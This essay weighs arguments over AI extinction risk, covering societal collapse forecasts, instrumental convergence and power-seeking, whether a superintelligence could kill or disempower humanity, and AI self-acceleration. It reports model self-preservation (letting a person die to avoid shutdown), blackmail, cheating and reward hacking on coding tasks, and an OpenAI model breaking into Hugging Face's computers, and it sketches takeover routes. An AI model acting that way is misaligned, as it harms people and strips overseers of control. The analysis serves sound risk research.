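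Nearly all of these societies lived by farming and had no modern medicine, global trade or weather forecasts. Kemp and colleagues urge care in drawing lessons from premodern cases. Modern transport can bring food to a region whose harvest has failed, although a network with a few dominant hubs can also spread a failure. Kemp counts AI among the dangers that modern Goliaths have created, so his book gives little support to the argument that collapse will come instead of dangerous AI.

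### What *The Limits to Growth* computed

The best-known forecast of collapse with dates comes from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their computer model, World3, simulates population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. Each quantity affects the others. For example, more factories produce more goods but also use up resources and pollute farmland.

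A simplified calculation shows how growth can turn into decline. Suppose three units of industrial capital produce one unit of output a year, people reinvest 30% of the output, and machinery lasts 14 years on average. With 100 units of capital, about 7.1 units wear out each year. While resources are plentiful, mining and drilling need only 5% of the capital. The other 95 units produce about 31.7 units of output, and people reinvest 9.5 of them, so industry grows. Once the easy deposits are gone, mining and drilling might need half of the capital. The other half then produces 16.7 units, and reinvestment falls to 5, so industry shrinks even though no resource has run out.

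In the model's standard run, in which people carry on as before, industrial output and food per person peak in the early 21st century and then fall steeply, and population falls later. If the model starts with twice as many resources, industry lasts longer, but pollution then causes the decline. Other runs avoid collapse through rapid technical progress or deliberate limits on population and industry. *The Limits to Growth* presents these as scenarios rather than predictions.

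Two later studies compared the model with real-world data. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) found that the data best fitted the scenarios with doubled resources and with rapid technical progress. Growth stops in both within about a decade of the study. The doubled-resources scenario then collapses, while the technology scenario declines only moderately, and the data couldn't show which one the world was following. *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the model's settings to match the historical record more closely. The recalibrated model still collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later than in the original standard run, which puts the turning point in the 2020s or early 2030s.

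The 1972 model's match with 50 years of history shows mainly that it was right about growth, and can't yet confirm its predictions of decline, because the scenarios are very similar until about 2020. Nebel and colleagues used the historical data to tune their version, so its good fit to the same data is not an independent test. They also caution that the model's equations apply to the period of growth, because people would reorganise their economies once a collapse began.

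Economists have objected since the 1970s that World3 has no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises. Miners then look for more, manufacturers switch to aluminium, and scrap dealers recycle old pipes. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over ten years, and all five did. The bet shows the risk of using the size of known deposits to predict when a resource will run short. It does not prove that resources will always get cheaper, because Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods. Prices do less to limit pollution, because a factory that emits carbon dioxide often pays nothing for the damage.

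### Linked shocks and the actuaries' warning

Writers on the "polycrisis" think the main danger comes from several moderate crises that make each other worse. In *Global Polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) distinguish slow stresses, such as rising debt or warming, from the sudden events that turn them into crises. They describe how trouble in one system, such as energy, can spread to others, such as food and finance. They offer a way to study these connections but give no date for a collapse.

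Sri Lanka shows how this can happen. Tax cuts had already weakened the government's finances when the pandemic kept tourists away. In 2021 the government abruptly banned synthetic fertiliser, and harvests fell. Then Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fuel and food prices. In 2022 Sri Lanka defaulted on its foreign debt, and protesters drove out the president. Each of these shocks alone would probably have done less damage. But the country did not collapse. It received an international loan, and its economy was growing again within two years.

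The economics blogger Noah Smith objected in 2022 that accounts of polycrisis pay too little attention to forces that counteract crises. High gas prices hurt European industry that year, for example, but also led governments to build solar and wind power faster. Sri Lanka could also get a loan to ease its crisis because the rest of the world was not in the same condition, though the polycrisis writers are right that such a rescue would fail if every country needed one at once.

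Actuaries, who calculate how much money an insurer needs to survive a very bad year, have tried to apply the same caution to the whole world. In *Planetary Solvency* (2025), Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter warn that without rapid policy changes, climate shocks could cost the world economy half its GDP between 2070 and 2090. The report's worst category combines 3°C of warming by 2050 with more than 4 billion deaths and the failure of many states.

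The actuaries' figure of 50% of GDP differs from the 2% to 15% that Burgess and colleagues cite partly because insurers consider what could plausibly go wrong, whereas the economic studies estimate what is likely. The actuaries also relied on judgement about tipping points and linked failures, which the economic models omit. The report argues persuasively that governments should prepare for more than the central estimate, but it doesn't derive a probability for its worst category. Warming from 1.3°C in 2024 to 3°C in 2050 would require a rise of about 0.65°C per decade, more than three times the average pace in Climate Action Tracker's projection for the rest of the century.

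### Whether shortages could stop superintelligence

A society short of energy and materials might never build a superintelligence. Several writers have argued that industrial society will run into such limits. Nate Hagens, a former financier who presents the podcast *The Great Simplification*, describes fossil fuels in *Economics for the Future* (2020) as a one-off inheritance that people mistake for income. He estimates that a barrel of oil does more work than a labourer does in four years. He expects economies to become smaller and simpler as the cheap energy runs down.

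The physicist Tom Murphy reached a similar conclusion from arithmetic in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, it increases tenfold each century, and within about 400 years the waste heat alone would make the Earth's surface as hot as boiling water. The calculation shows convincingly that energy use can't keep growing on Earth forever, but it is of very little use for predicting the next 20 years.

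Richard Heinberg of the Post Carbon Institute, an American think tank, argued in *The End of Growth* (2011) that economic growth was already ending because of expensive oil, debt and environmental damage. The world economy has since grown by roughly half. Jem Bendell, a British professor of sustainability, wrote in *Deep Adaptation* (2018) that climate change had made near-term social collapse inevitable. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt replied in *The Faulty Science, Doomism, and Flawed Conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (2020) that Bendell had misread the research, particularly on tipping points, and that the evidence pointed to grave danger but not to certain collapse.

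All four works predate ChatGPT and discuss industrial growth in general. The argument is stronger for advanced chips, because few products depend on so many distant suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of the most advanced chips. Much of the very pure quartz used in crucibles for melting silicon comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Without long-distance trade, the world could not make these chips.

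Hurricane Helene tested part of this chain in September 2024, when floods closed the Spruce Pine mines. The mines began to reopen within weeks, and chipmakers kept working with the quartz they had in stock. Climate Action Tracker cites a larger shock, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, as a reminder that dependence on fossil fuels makes countries vulnerable. Container ships also carry Qatar's helium, which chip factories need, through the strait. Yet if the figure Faisal reports is right, AI's time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026. A supply chain with many weak points can recover when one fails, but several failures at once would be much harder to survive with no functioning country to organise repairs.

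A general shortage of energy would have to be severe to stop AI research. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use just under 3% in 2030. If the world lost a tenth of its electricity, the remainder would still be many times what data centres need. Governments that see AI as vital to their security might give it priority over other users, as they have with weapons factories in wartime. Local limits are tighter, because a data centre needs a connection to its local grid, which can take years to build.

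Lack of money could stop AI development sooner than lack of fuel. Most AI companies spend far more on chips and buildings than they earn, so they need investors who will wait years for a profit. A financial crisis caused by crop failures or war could frighten those investors away even if fuel were still available. Such a crisis would probably delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, since the published methods, the trained engineers and most of the chips would still exist when the economy recovered. To prevent it permanently, a collapse would have to destroy the chip industry and last long enough for people to lose the skills to rebuild it.

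People can worry about the climate without expecting collapse to come before superintelligence. The political scientist Mark Beeson has long written alarming articles about the environment, but after reading Yudkowsky and Soares, he concluded in *From climate crisis to AI catastrophe* that superintelligence might be the greater threat. He argues that people at least understand what causes climate change and know of possible remedies, and he doesn't think the same is true of superintelligence.

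## Whether AI systems would seek power against human interests

Beeson's fear of superintelligence, like Yudkowsky and Soares's, depends on the system having some reason to act against people. The argument usually given is instrumental convergence, the claim that survival, resources and power help with almost any goal. Critics doubt that this would give an AI system a motive to harm humanity. Some evidence also shows how real models misbehave and how well developers have corrected them.

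### From wanting money to robbing a bank

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) agrees that power is useful but thinks the standard arguments fall well short of what they need to show. He separates two claims that Bostrom combined. The first, "Goal Realization", is that a few things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, "Goal Pursuit", is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.

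An agent may decline to pursue something useful because it cares about other things too. Thorstad says money would serve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents also pursue useful things to different degrees. Most people work for money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The extinction argument therefore needs what Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

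That standard is fair for the claim that everyone dies if *anyone* builds a superintelligence, but it is too strict for estimating risk. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some systems seek power. If 200 systems each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 87%. Real systems wouldn't be independent, since a few companies train most of the leading ones. Well-behaved systems might also help stop the others.

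### How large a flaw the argument needs

A common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will build misaligned systems, and that misaligned systems will seek power. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens nobody. To be dangerous, a misaligned system would have to place far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight on something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm.

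An AI system that values both curing patients and avoiding human disempowerment could still be a threat if the value it places on cures has no upper limit. Suppose it counts disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 points and each cured patient as a gain of one. It would accept disempowerment in exchange for 1,001 cures. If its total gain from cures were capped at 500 points, it would not accept disempowerment for any number of cures.

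Researchers have many examples of AI systems that learned the wrong goal. An agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another, which was supposed to use keys to open chests, collected keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far worse case, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs.

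Thorstad doubts that an advanced system would make such crude mistakes. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, which refused to infect anyone and explained that the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. He also expects wrong goals to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied situations.

GPT-4o's answer shows that it understood the request, which is good evidence against the old picture of an AI that follows instructions too literally. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would do, since a model can describe the right action without taking it. It also doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's main worry, which is about a system's goals rather than its understanding. But Thorstad is right that the tomato and key examples come from very simple systems, and that neither shows a flaw nearly large enough to make an AI sacrifice humanity.

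### The theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. The best-known result comes from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and co-authors. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. They define the power of a state *s* as

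(1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the definition leaves out because power concerns the future. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

In a simple example, an agent can either shut down, which means staying in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and move freely between them. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one random number. The power of either state in the room is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers, because the agent can settle in whichever state it prefers. If the agent can step straight into any of the three states, it will choose the room two times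 in three. With 99 states in the room, it would do so 99 times in 100.

Turner and co-authors proved a more general version. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to states favour the option that leads to more states as favour the option that leads to fewer. Since shutdown usually leads to only one state, most assignments favour staying switched on.

Thorstad accepts the proof but not the conclusion people draw from it, because an agent that avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily want to disempower anyone. "Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent devoted to saving whales would want that too. The claim that agents would take resources from everyone else appears in the 2021 paper only as a conjecture. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving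 it fewer others to interact with.

He then shows how much the result depends on how people count states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave. In each state, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most shuffles now favour entering Dreamland. If that predicts what real systems would do, engineers could make AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, counting states is also a poor guide to how it would regard shutdown.

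Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling of values between outcomes. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

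These objections work against anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. They also apply to MIRI's treatment of an AI's goals as a random draw from the possible ones. But Thorstad is decent partly because of human sympathy and a long upbringing, and the two sides disagree about whether training gives an AI anything equivalent.

### What would repair the argument

Following Gallow, Thorstad concludes that an argument that assumes almost nothing about AI systems can't show that they would seek power dangerously. To repair the argument, someone would have to specify how the system is built, how it learns what to value, what situations it trains in and what kind of power it would seek.

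AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* considers the assumption that an AI system would be a "utility maximiser", which always takes the action that scores highest on a fixed measure. Such an agent would have reason to control anything that could affect its score, potentially including every resource in the universe. But AI Impacts doubts that commercial pressure and training favour this kind of agent, because companies want systems that complete tasks such as accounting without seizing control of other things to protect the result.

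Defenders of the argument can reply with an assumption closer to what companies do. Developers use reinforcement learning to train agents to complete long tasks despite obstacles, and sometimes the obstacle is a person or a rule. This makes some conflict between the task and people's interests quite likely. But the assumption doesn't establish how much weight training gives to the task and how much to people's interests, and without that the argument still can't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

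### Whether anyone can test the claim

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. All three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that a theory can't be tested in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none about earlier systems.

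Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining away evidence. They argue that millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never appeared in its training, and hardly anyone catches it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this friendly behaviour proves little because developers trained the models to act that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could doubt anybody's friendliness on similar grounds. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

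The book's online appendix lists some bad behaviour by real models. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and in a scenario Anthropic invented, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of "alien drives" in this behaviour, but Barnett and colleagues point out that blackmail and cheating are very human.

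They also reject the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every weight in the network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. In that respect the analogy is better than the one with squirrels, but parents start with a brain that already evolved to care what other people think.

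Human-like motives may not make an AI much safer than alien ones. A commenter on the essay objects that a human who became superintelligent could also cause a disaster through ordinary selfishness. Conversely, Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motives could still be safe if it followed instructions in the situations that matter.

Another commenter gives the main argument against the charge that predictions of AI power-seeking can't be tested. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today doesn't mean the prediction has failed. If researchers do produce it in a weaker system, critics tend to dismiss the experiment as artificial.

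Barnett and colleagues are right that many pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a dangerous model would behave well in 95% of everyday situations and a safe one in 99%. Someone who started with even odds that a model was dangerous would lower the probability only to 49% after seeing it behave well once, but to under 2% after 100 independent cases. But in all of these cases the model had no chance of taking over the world. However many there are, they can show only that it behaves well while people are in control, not what it would do if that changed.

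MIRI's confidence is hard to justify because nobody can test its claim in time. The claim may still be true, so the worry remains, but a probability above 90% needs better support. Confidence that a superintelligence would be safe is hard to justify for the same reason.

Arepo, who isn't an expert in the field, similarly argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026) that people have defined instrumental convergence too vaguely for it to predict much. Omohundro's version is hard to refute, because an AI that resists being switched off would confirm it, and one that doesn't could be a case where training had counteracted the drive.

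### Pinker on intelligence and ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, criticizes the scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, a superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills everyone because people have become "too much of an impediment". Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker had already called most such scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026).

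Pinker's objection about motive goes back to *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay that predates ChatGPT. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that it doesn't determine what the goal is. In his view, people want to dominate rivals and amass resources because their brains were shaped by natural selection, which is competitive. A machine that people design need not have those desires, however clever it is. He finds it no more plausible that an AI would wreck the world by following a careless instruction, since such an AI would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant.

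Pinker separates intelligence from goals, which is almost the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and people who believe AI is dangerous accept that thesis too. They expect an AI to seek power because it helps achieve other goals, not because the AI enjoys power. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and a commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an online discussion, suggested that Pinker might not have read about it.

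The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to make much the same objection as Pinker. In a recorded but unreleased conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now regards his old objections as first reactions to the subject that already have standard replies. One such reply is that a chess program pursues checkmate without wanting it in any human sense. He remains very unsure how worried to be.

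In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) first disputes Pinker's view that people wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising. He replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that some later model will surpass humans. Alexander's argument is stronger than Pinker's, but it doesn't settle whether AI systems would seek power, because a more capable system need not be more ambitious.

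Pinker's objection still counts against stories in which an AI craves domination for its own sake. It is weaker against a system that learns its goals in training, since nobody designs those goals directly. Reinforcement learning rewards agents for getting past obstacles, even though it involves no struggle for food and mates. The behaviour of real models is a better guide to the results of such training than comparisons with primates.

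### What present models have done

Barnett and colleagues accept that some faults of present models are worth worrying about, namely flattery and reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure, for example by cheating on coding tasks. They think the most plausible future risks are those with precedents like these.

A model can have either fault without seeking power. But both faults occur in large commercial models, so simple systems like the one with the bucket aren't the only ones that learn the wrong lesson from a reward. This weakens Thorstad's expectation that such mistakes will fade as systems grow more capable. It doesn't show how much harm a model would do to get a higher score, because cheating on a coding task does little harm to other people.

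In a scenario invented by Anthropic, several models let a person die to preserve themselves, which is closer to what instrumental convergence predicts. This shows that present models can put their own survival above a human life, but not how often they would do so when researchers haven't built the situation to force that choice. The models may also have been imitating the many stories in which machines fight to survive. A superintelligence might have quite different goals and might know whether the situation was real.

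During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the computers of a real company, Hugging Face. If it did so to get a better result, that is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, since access to someone else's computers was useful for its task. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on how much further a model would go, and one break-in is little evidence of that.

There is also evidence on the other side. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, even though nobody had found a general solution to alignment. OpenAI released each model, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. Barnett and colleagues expect this approach to keep working because AI systems will spend some time in a position like Microsoft's, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that time, people could still notice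 and correct faults.

The lack of concealment is reassuring, but the evidence is limited and comes from the company that made the models. Even if the four cases were a random sample, finding no concealment in them would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 53%. The openness of models that believed they were in a simulation also can't show what a superintelligence would do if it knew the stakes were real.

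## Whether a superintelligence could kill every human

To cause human extinction, an AI system that turned against people would need a way to kill all of the more than 8 billion people living across every continent and thousands of islands. Many of the disasters people fear from AI would fall well short of that. Axios mentions a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure and a concentration of power that brings down civilisation, and either could leave a great many survivors.

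### RAND's three cases

RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. The report's lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team set motive aside and asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tested it against scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

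They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Nine countries hold just over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, the team expects some people to survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The team found disease harder to rule out. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that engineered diseases could be more lethal than that, and that an AI might be able to spread them worldwide. The main obstacle to extinction is that communities would isolate themselves. If a disease killed everyone who caught it but missed one person in 1,000, about 8 million people would survive, and the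 AI would have to kill them some other way.

The team didn't think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, since people could move as far as the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to have a few hundred million tonnes of them produced without anyone stopping it.

The study didn't confirm its hypothesis, because in two of the three cases the team found an extremely difficult route to extinction that they couldn't rule out.

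Vermeer says an AI could kill every human only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and kept going after the society that maintained it had collapsed. He also says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident.

The first requirement makes sense for a deliberate attack but not for every way people could die. In MIRI's waste-heat scenario, the AI has no objective concerning people. It does need an industry that can run and expand without human workers, which is close to RAND's fourth requirement.

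### What an AI would still need from people

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 statement on extinction, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give this dependence as their main reason for doubting that a rogue AI would kill everyone. They argue that when one species wipes out another, greater intelligence is not usually the reason. For example, the spread of plants may have helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian, and many of the animals that died were presumably more intelligent than plants.

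One species can destroy another by competing for resources, by hunting it or by changing its environment. Richards and colleagues argue that AI does none of these to people at present. AI depends on people to mine its metals, build its power stations, make its chips and lay its cables. A superintelligence would presumably know this and want to preserve humanity, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only once machines ran the whole chain from mine to data centre. They expect that to take a long time, partly because each robot has to be built, whereas software can be copied almost instantly. Governments could intervene at many points along the way and could refuse to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

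This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would kill everyone as soon as it appeared. But an AI that needed workers wouldn't need all 8 billion people, and it would have a reason to build robots to replace the ones it did need. The opportunities to intervene also help only if someone takes them. A company automates a copper mine to cut costs, and a government is unlikely to forbid that just because it makes AI slightly less dependent on people.

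### Marcus's missing step

Two days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Marcus responded to an interview in which Coxon told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus argued that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how every human would die. He wrote that he had "never, ever seen" anyone in Coxon's camp do this "with nuance and sophistication". He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction weak. He also thinks these writers underestimate people and know nothing about how war works.

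Marcus takes other dangers from AI seriously. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he didn't sign the later statement on extinction, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023).

Military history gives Marcus's objection some support. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban but still lost Afghanistan after 20 years. The comparison is limited, though, because the United States could withdraw and never aimed to kill the whole population. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to the chess engine Stockfish, whose victory is predictable even though its moves aren't. This doesn't fully answer Marcus, because the rules of chess guarantee that checkmate is possible, and nothing equivalent guarantees that an AI could kill everyone.

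### Whether the appeal to unknown methods is testable

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, responded to RAND in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that the study gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known methods, and argued that the team was trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves.

The Observatory is right that the RAND study can't set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do. Although one workable method would show that extinction was possible, the failure of three would not show whether a fourth could work. A reader replied that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should have named a method RAND had missed.

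A general in 1825 couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive than anything he knew. Yet RAND estimates that even using all of them would probably leave survivors. New weapons can therefore make it much easier to kill huge numbers of people without making it possible to kill everyone. This is only weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the people who built nuclear weapons hoped to survive a war themselves.

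If someone answers every physical obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it, no evidence could count against the claim that it could kill everyone. The Observatory admits that its scenarios are speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove them. A testable version of the claim would have to specify details such as how many robots the AI controlled, how much energy it could use and how long it had before people noticed. Until someone supplies them, the possibility of unknown methods is a good reason to put the risk above zero but gives little support for an estimate above 90%.

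### Taking control first

The Observatory's better argument is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. That was about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. An AI might also win without killing most people, by showing its strength, manipulating what people believe or hiring helpers with stolen money. Once in control, it could take as long as it liked to cause extinction.

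The ratio makes conquest look easier than it was, because the German army had already invaded and was winning. The Dutch also had reason to think most of them would live if they surrendered. People who knew that surrender meant death for everyone would have much less reason to stop fighting. But the occupation shows how control can make killing easier. Using Dutch population records and the help of Dutch officials, the Germans deported and murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. Foreign armies eventually drove the occupiers out, but there would be no outside force to do that if an AI controlled the whole world.

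An AI that had taken control would no longer face several of the obstacles that RAND found. It would not have to hide, and it could search for isolated communities over decades. It would still need a reason to make the effort. Humans are far more intelligent than rats but have never got rid of them, mostly because killing the last ones would take more effort than it was worth. Conservationists did make the effort on the island of South Georgia, where rats were eating the chicks of rare seabirds, and after several years of work they declared the island free of rats in 2018.

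The AI's motive, which RAND deliberately left out, therefore matters to the Observatory's argument, because an AI that only wanted to prevent interference might stop once people were powerless.

This argument is easier to test than the appeal to unknown methods. Researchers can measure how much mining, power generation and chipmaking still depend on human workers, and how much authority armed forces give to AI. The reassurance from Richards and colleagues would be much weaker if robots started to build and repair most other robots. But if factories still needed millions of people long after AI had surpassed humans at desk work, killing everyone would still be a very bad plan for the AI.

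### Ways people could survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one of these. The paper describes four ways a premise could fail, which the researcher Rory Svarc sets out in a critique of it. The table below lists these four first, then the two physical reasons for survival from RAND and from Richards and colleagues.

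| Why people survive | What this requires | Would people also stay in control? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Yes, unless weaker systems gradually take over |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research, and the ban holds wherever someone could do it | Yes, with the same exception |
| Alignment | The goals of extremely powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity | Only if those goals include leaving people in charge |
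| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity | Yes, if they also catch systems that only want control |
| People are too scattered | Some communities escape both the first attack and any later search | Not necessarily |
| People are too useful | Machines can't maintain themselves without human workers | Not necessarily |

Cappelen and colleagues don't include the last two, perhaps because they define destruction so broadly. Svarc explains in *Defending Alignment* that their definition covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to control their own destiny. If only a few thousand people survived on remote islands, that would count as destruction but not extinction.

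Humanity is destroyed in this sense only if all four of the original survival stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the total risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, the total is about 41%. For the total to fall below 1%, each story needs, on average, a better than two-thirds chance of working. One cause could also make several of them fail. A race between two countries, for example, could prevent a ban and leave little time for oversight.

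Svarc objects that Cappelen and colleagues show how AI systems might come into conflict with people, but not how the conflict would end in destruction. Nation-states also favour some people over others and fight over their interests, yet this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that people may be unable to deter AI systems far more powerful than they are, and that nation-states also pose a serious risk of extinction over thousands of years. The point about deterrence is good, since countries restrain each other partly by being able to retaliate. It explains why people might fail to stop an attack, but not why an AI would continue until nobody was left.

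### Why loss of control needs less

An AI could take permanent control without meeting all of RAND's requirements. It wouldn't need to aim for extinction or operate without people, whom it could keep as workers. It would still need power over important physical systems and enough human cooperation to get that power. The AI's dependence on people, which Richards and colleagues find reassuring, offers little protection here, since rulers have always depended on the people they ruled.

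*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. A disaster leads to any of them only if four things happen, each of which requires its own evidence: an initial failure causes serious harm, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and the survivors cannot preserve or recover what they need.

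Their way of adding up the risk can be written as

*p* × (1 − *q*) + *g*.

Here *p* is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, *q* is the chance that humanity then avoids all three outcomes, and *g* is the chance of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate these numbers. If *p* were 10%, *q* 90% and *g* 3%, the total would be 4%, and three-quarters of it would come from futures without such a catastrophe.

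People could lose control by handing decisions to AI one at a time. A bank might let AI approve loans, a ministry might let it draft budgets and an army might let it plan operations, each because AI did the job better. Eventually, officials might keep their formal powers but no longer understand the systems well enough to overrule them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a related danger, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

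Some researchers expect gradual disempowerment to end in extinction. One of them, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks humanity could be more likely than not to lose all its power and die out, suddenly or gradually. That could happen if machines took over farmland for their own purposes and people could not get it back. But humanity could also survive without power for a very long time if the machines had no use for the land or needed human labour.

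Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions is not the same as losing control permanently. People often let others decide for them while keeping the ability to change the rules or choose someone else. A bank that stopped trusting its AI loan system could return the work to its staff if some of them still knew how to assess a loan. If it had dismissed all those people 30 years earlier, it would first have to train new ones, and it might need the AI to teach them.

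## Whether AI can keep accelerating its own development

Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years depend heavily on AI speeding up AI research. Hardly anyone disputes that AI already helps, but people disagree about whether each improvement will bring the next one sooner, or whether the research will become more difficult faster than AI gets better at it.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

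Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress could become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if AI companies hired no more researchers and bought no more chips. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to one that improves itself without human help.

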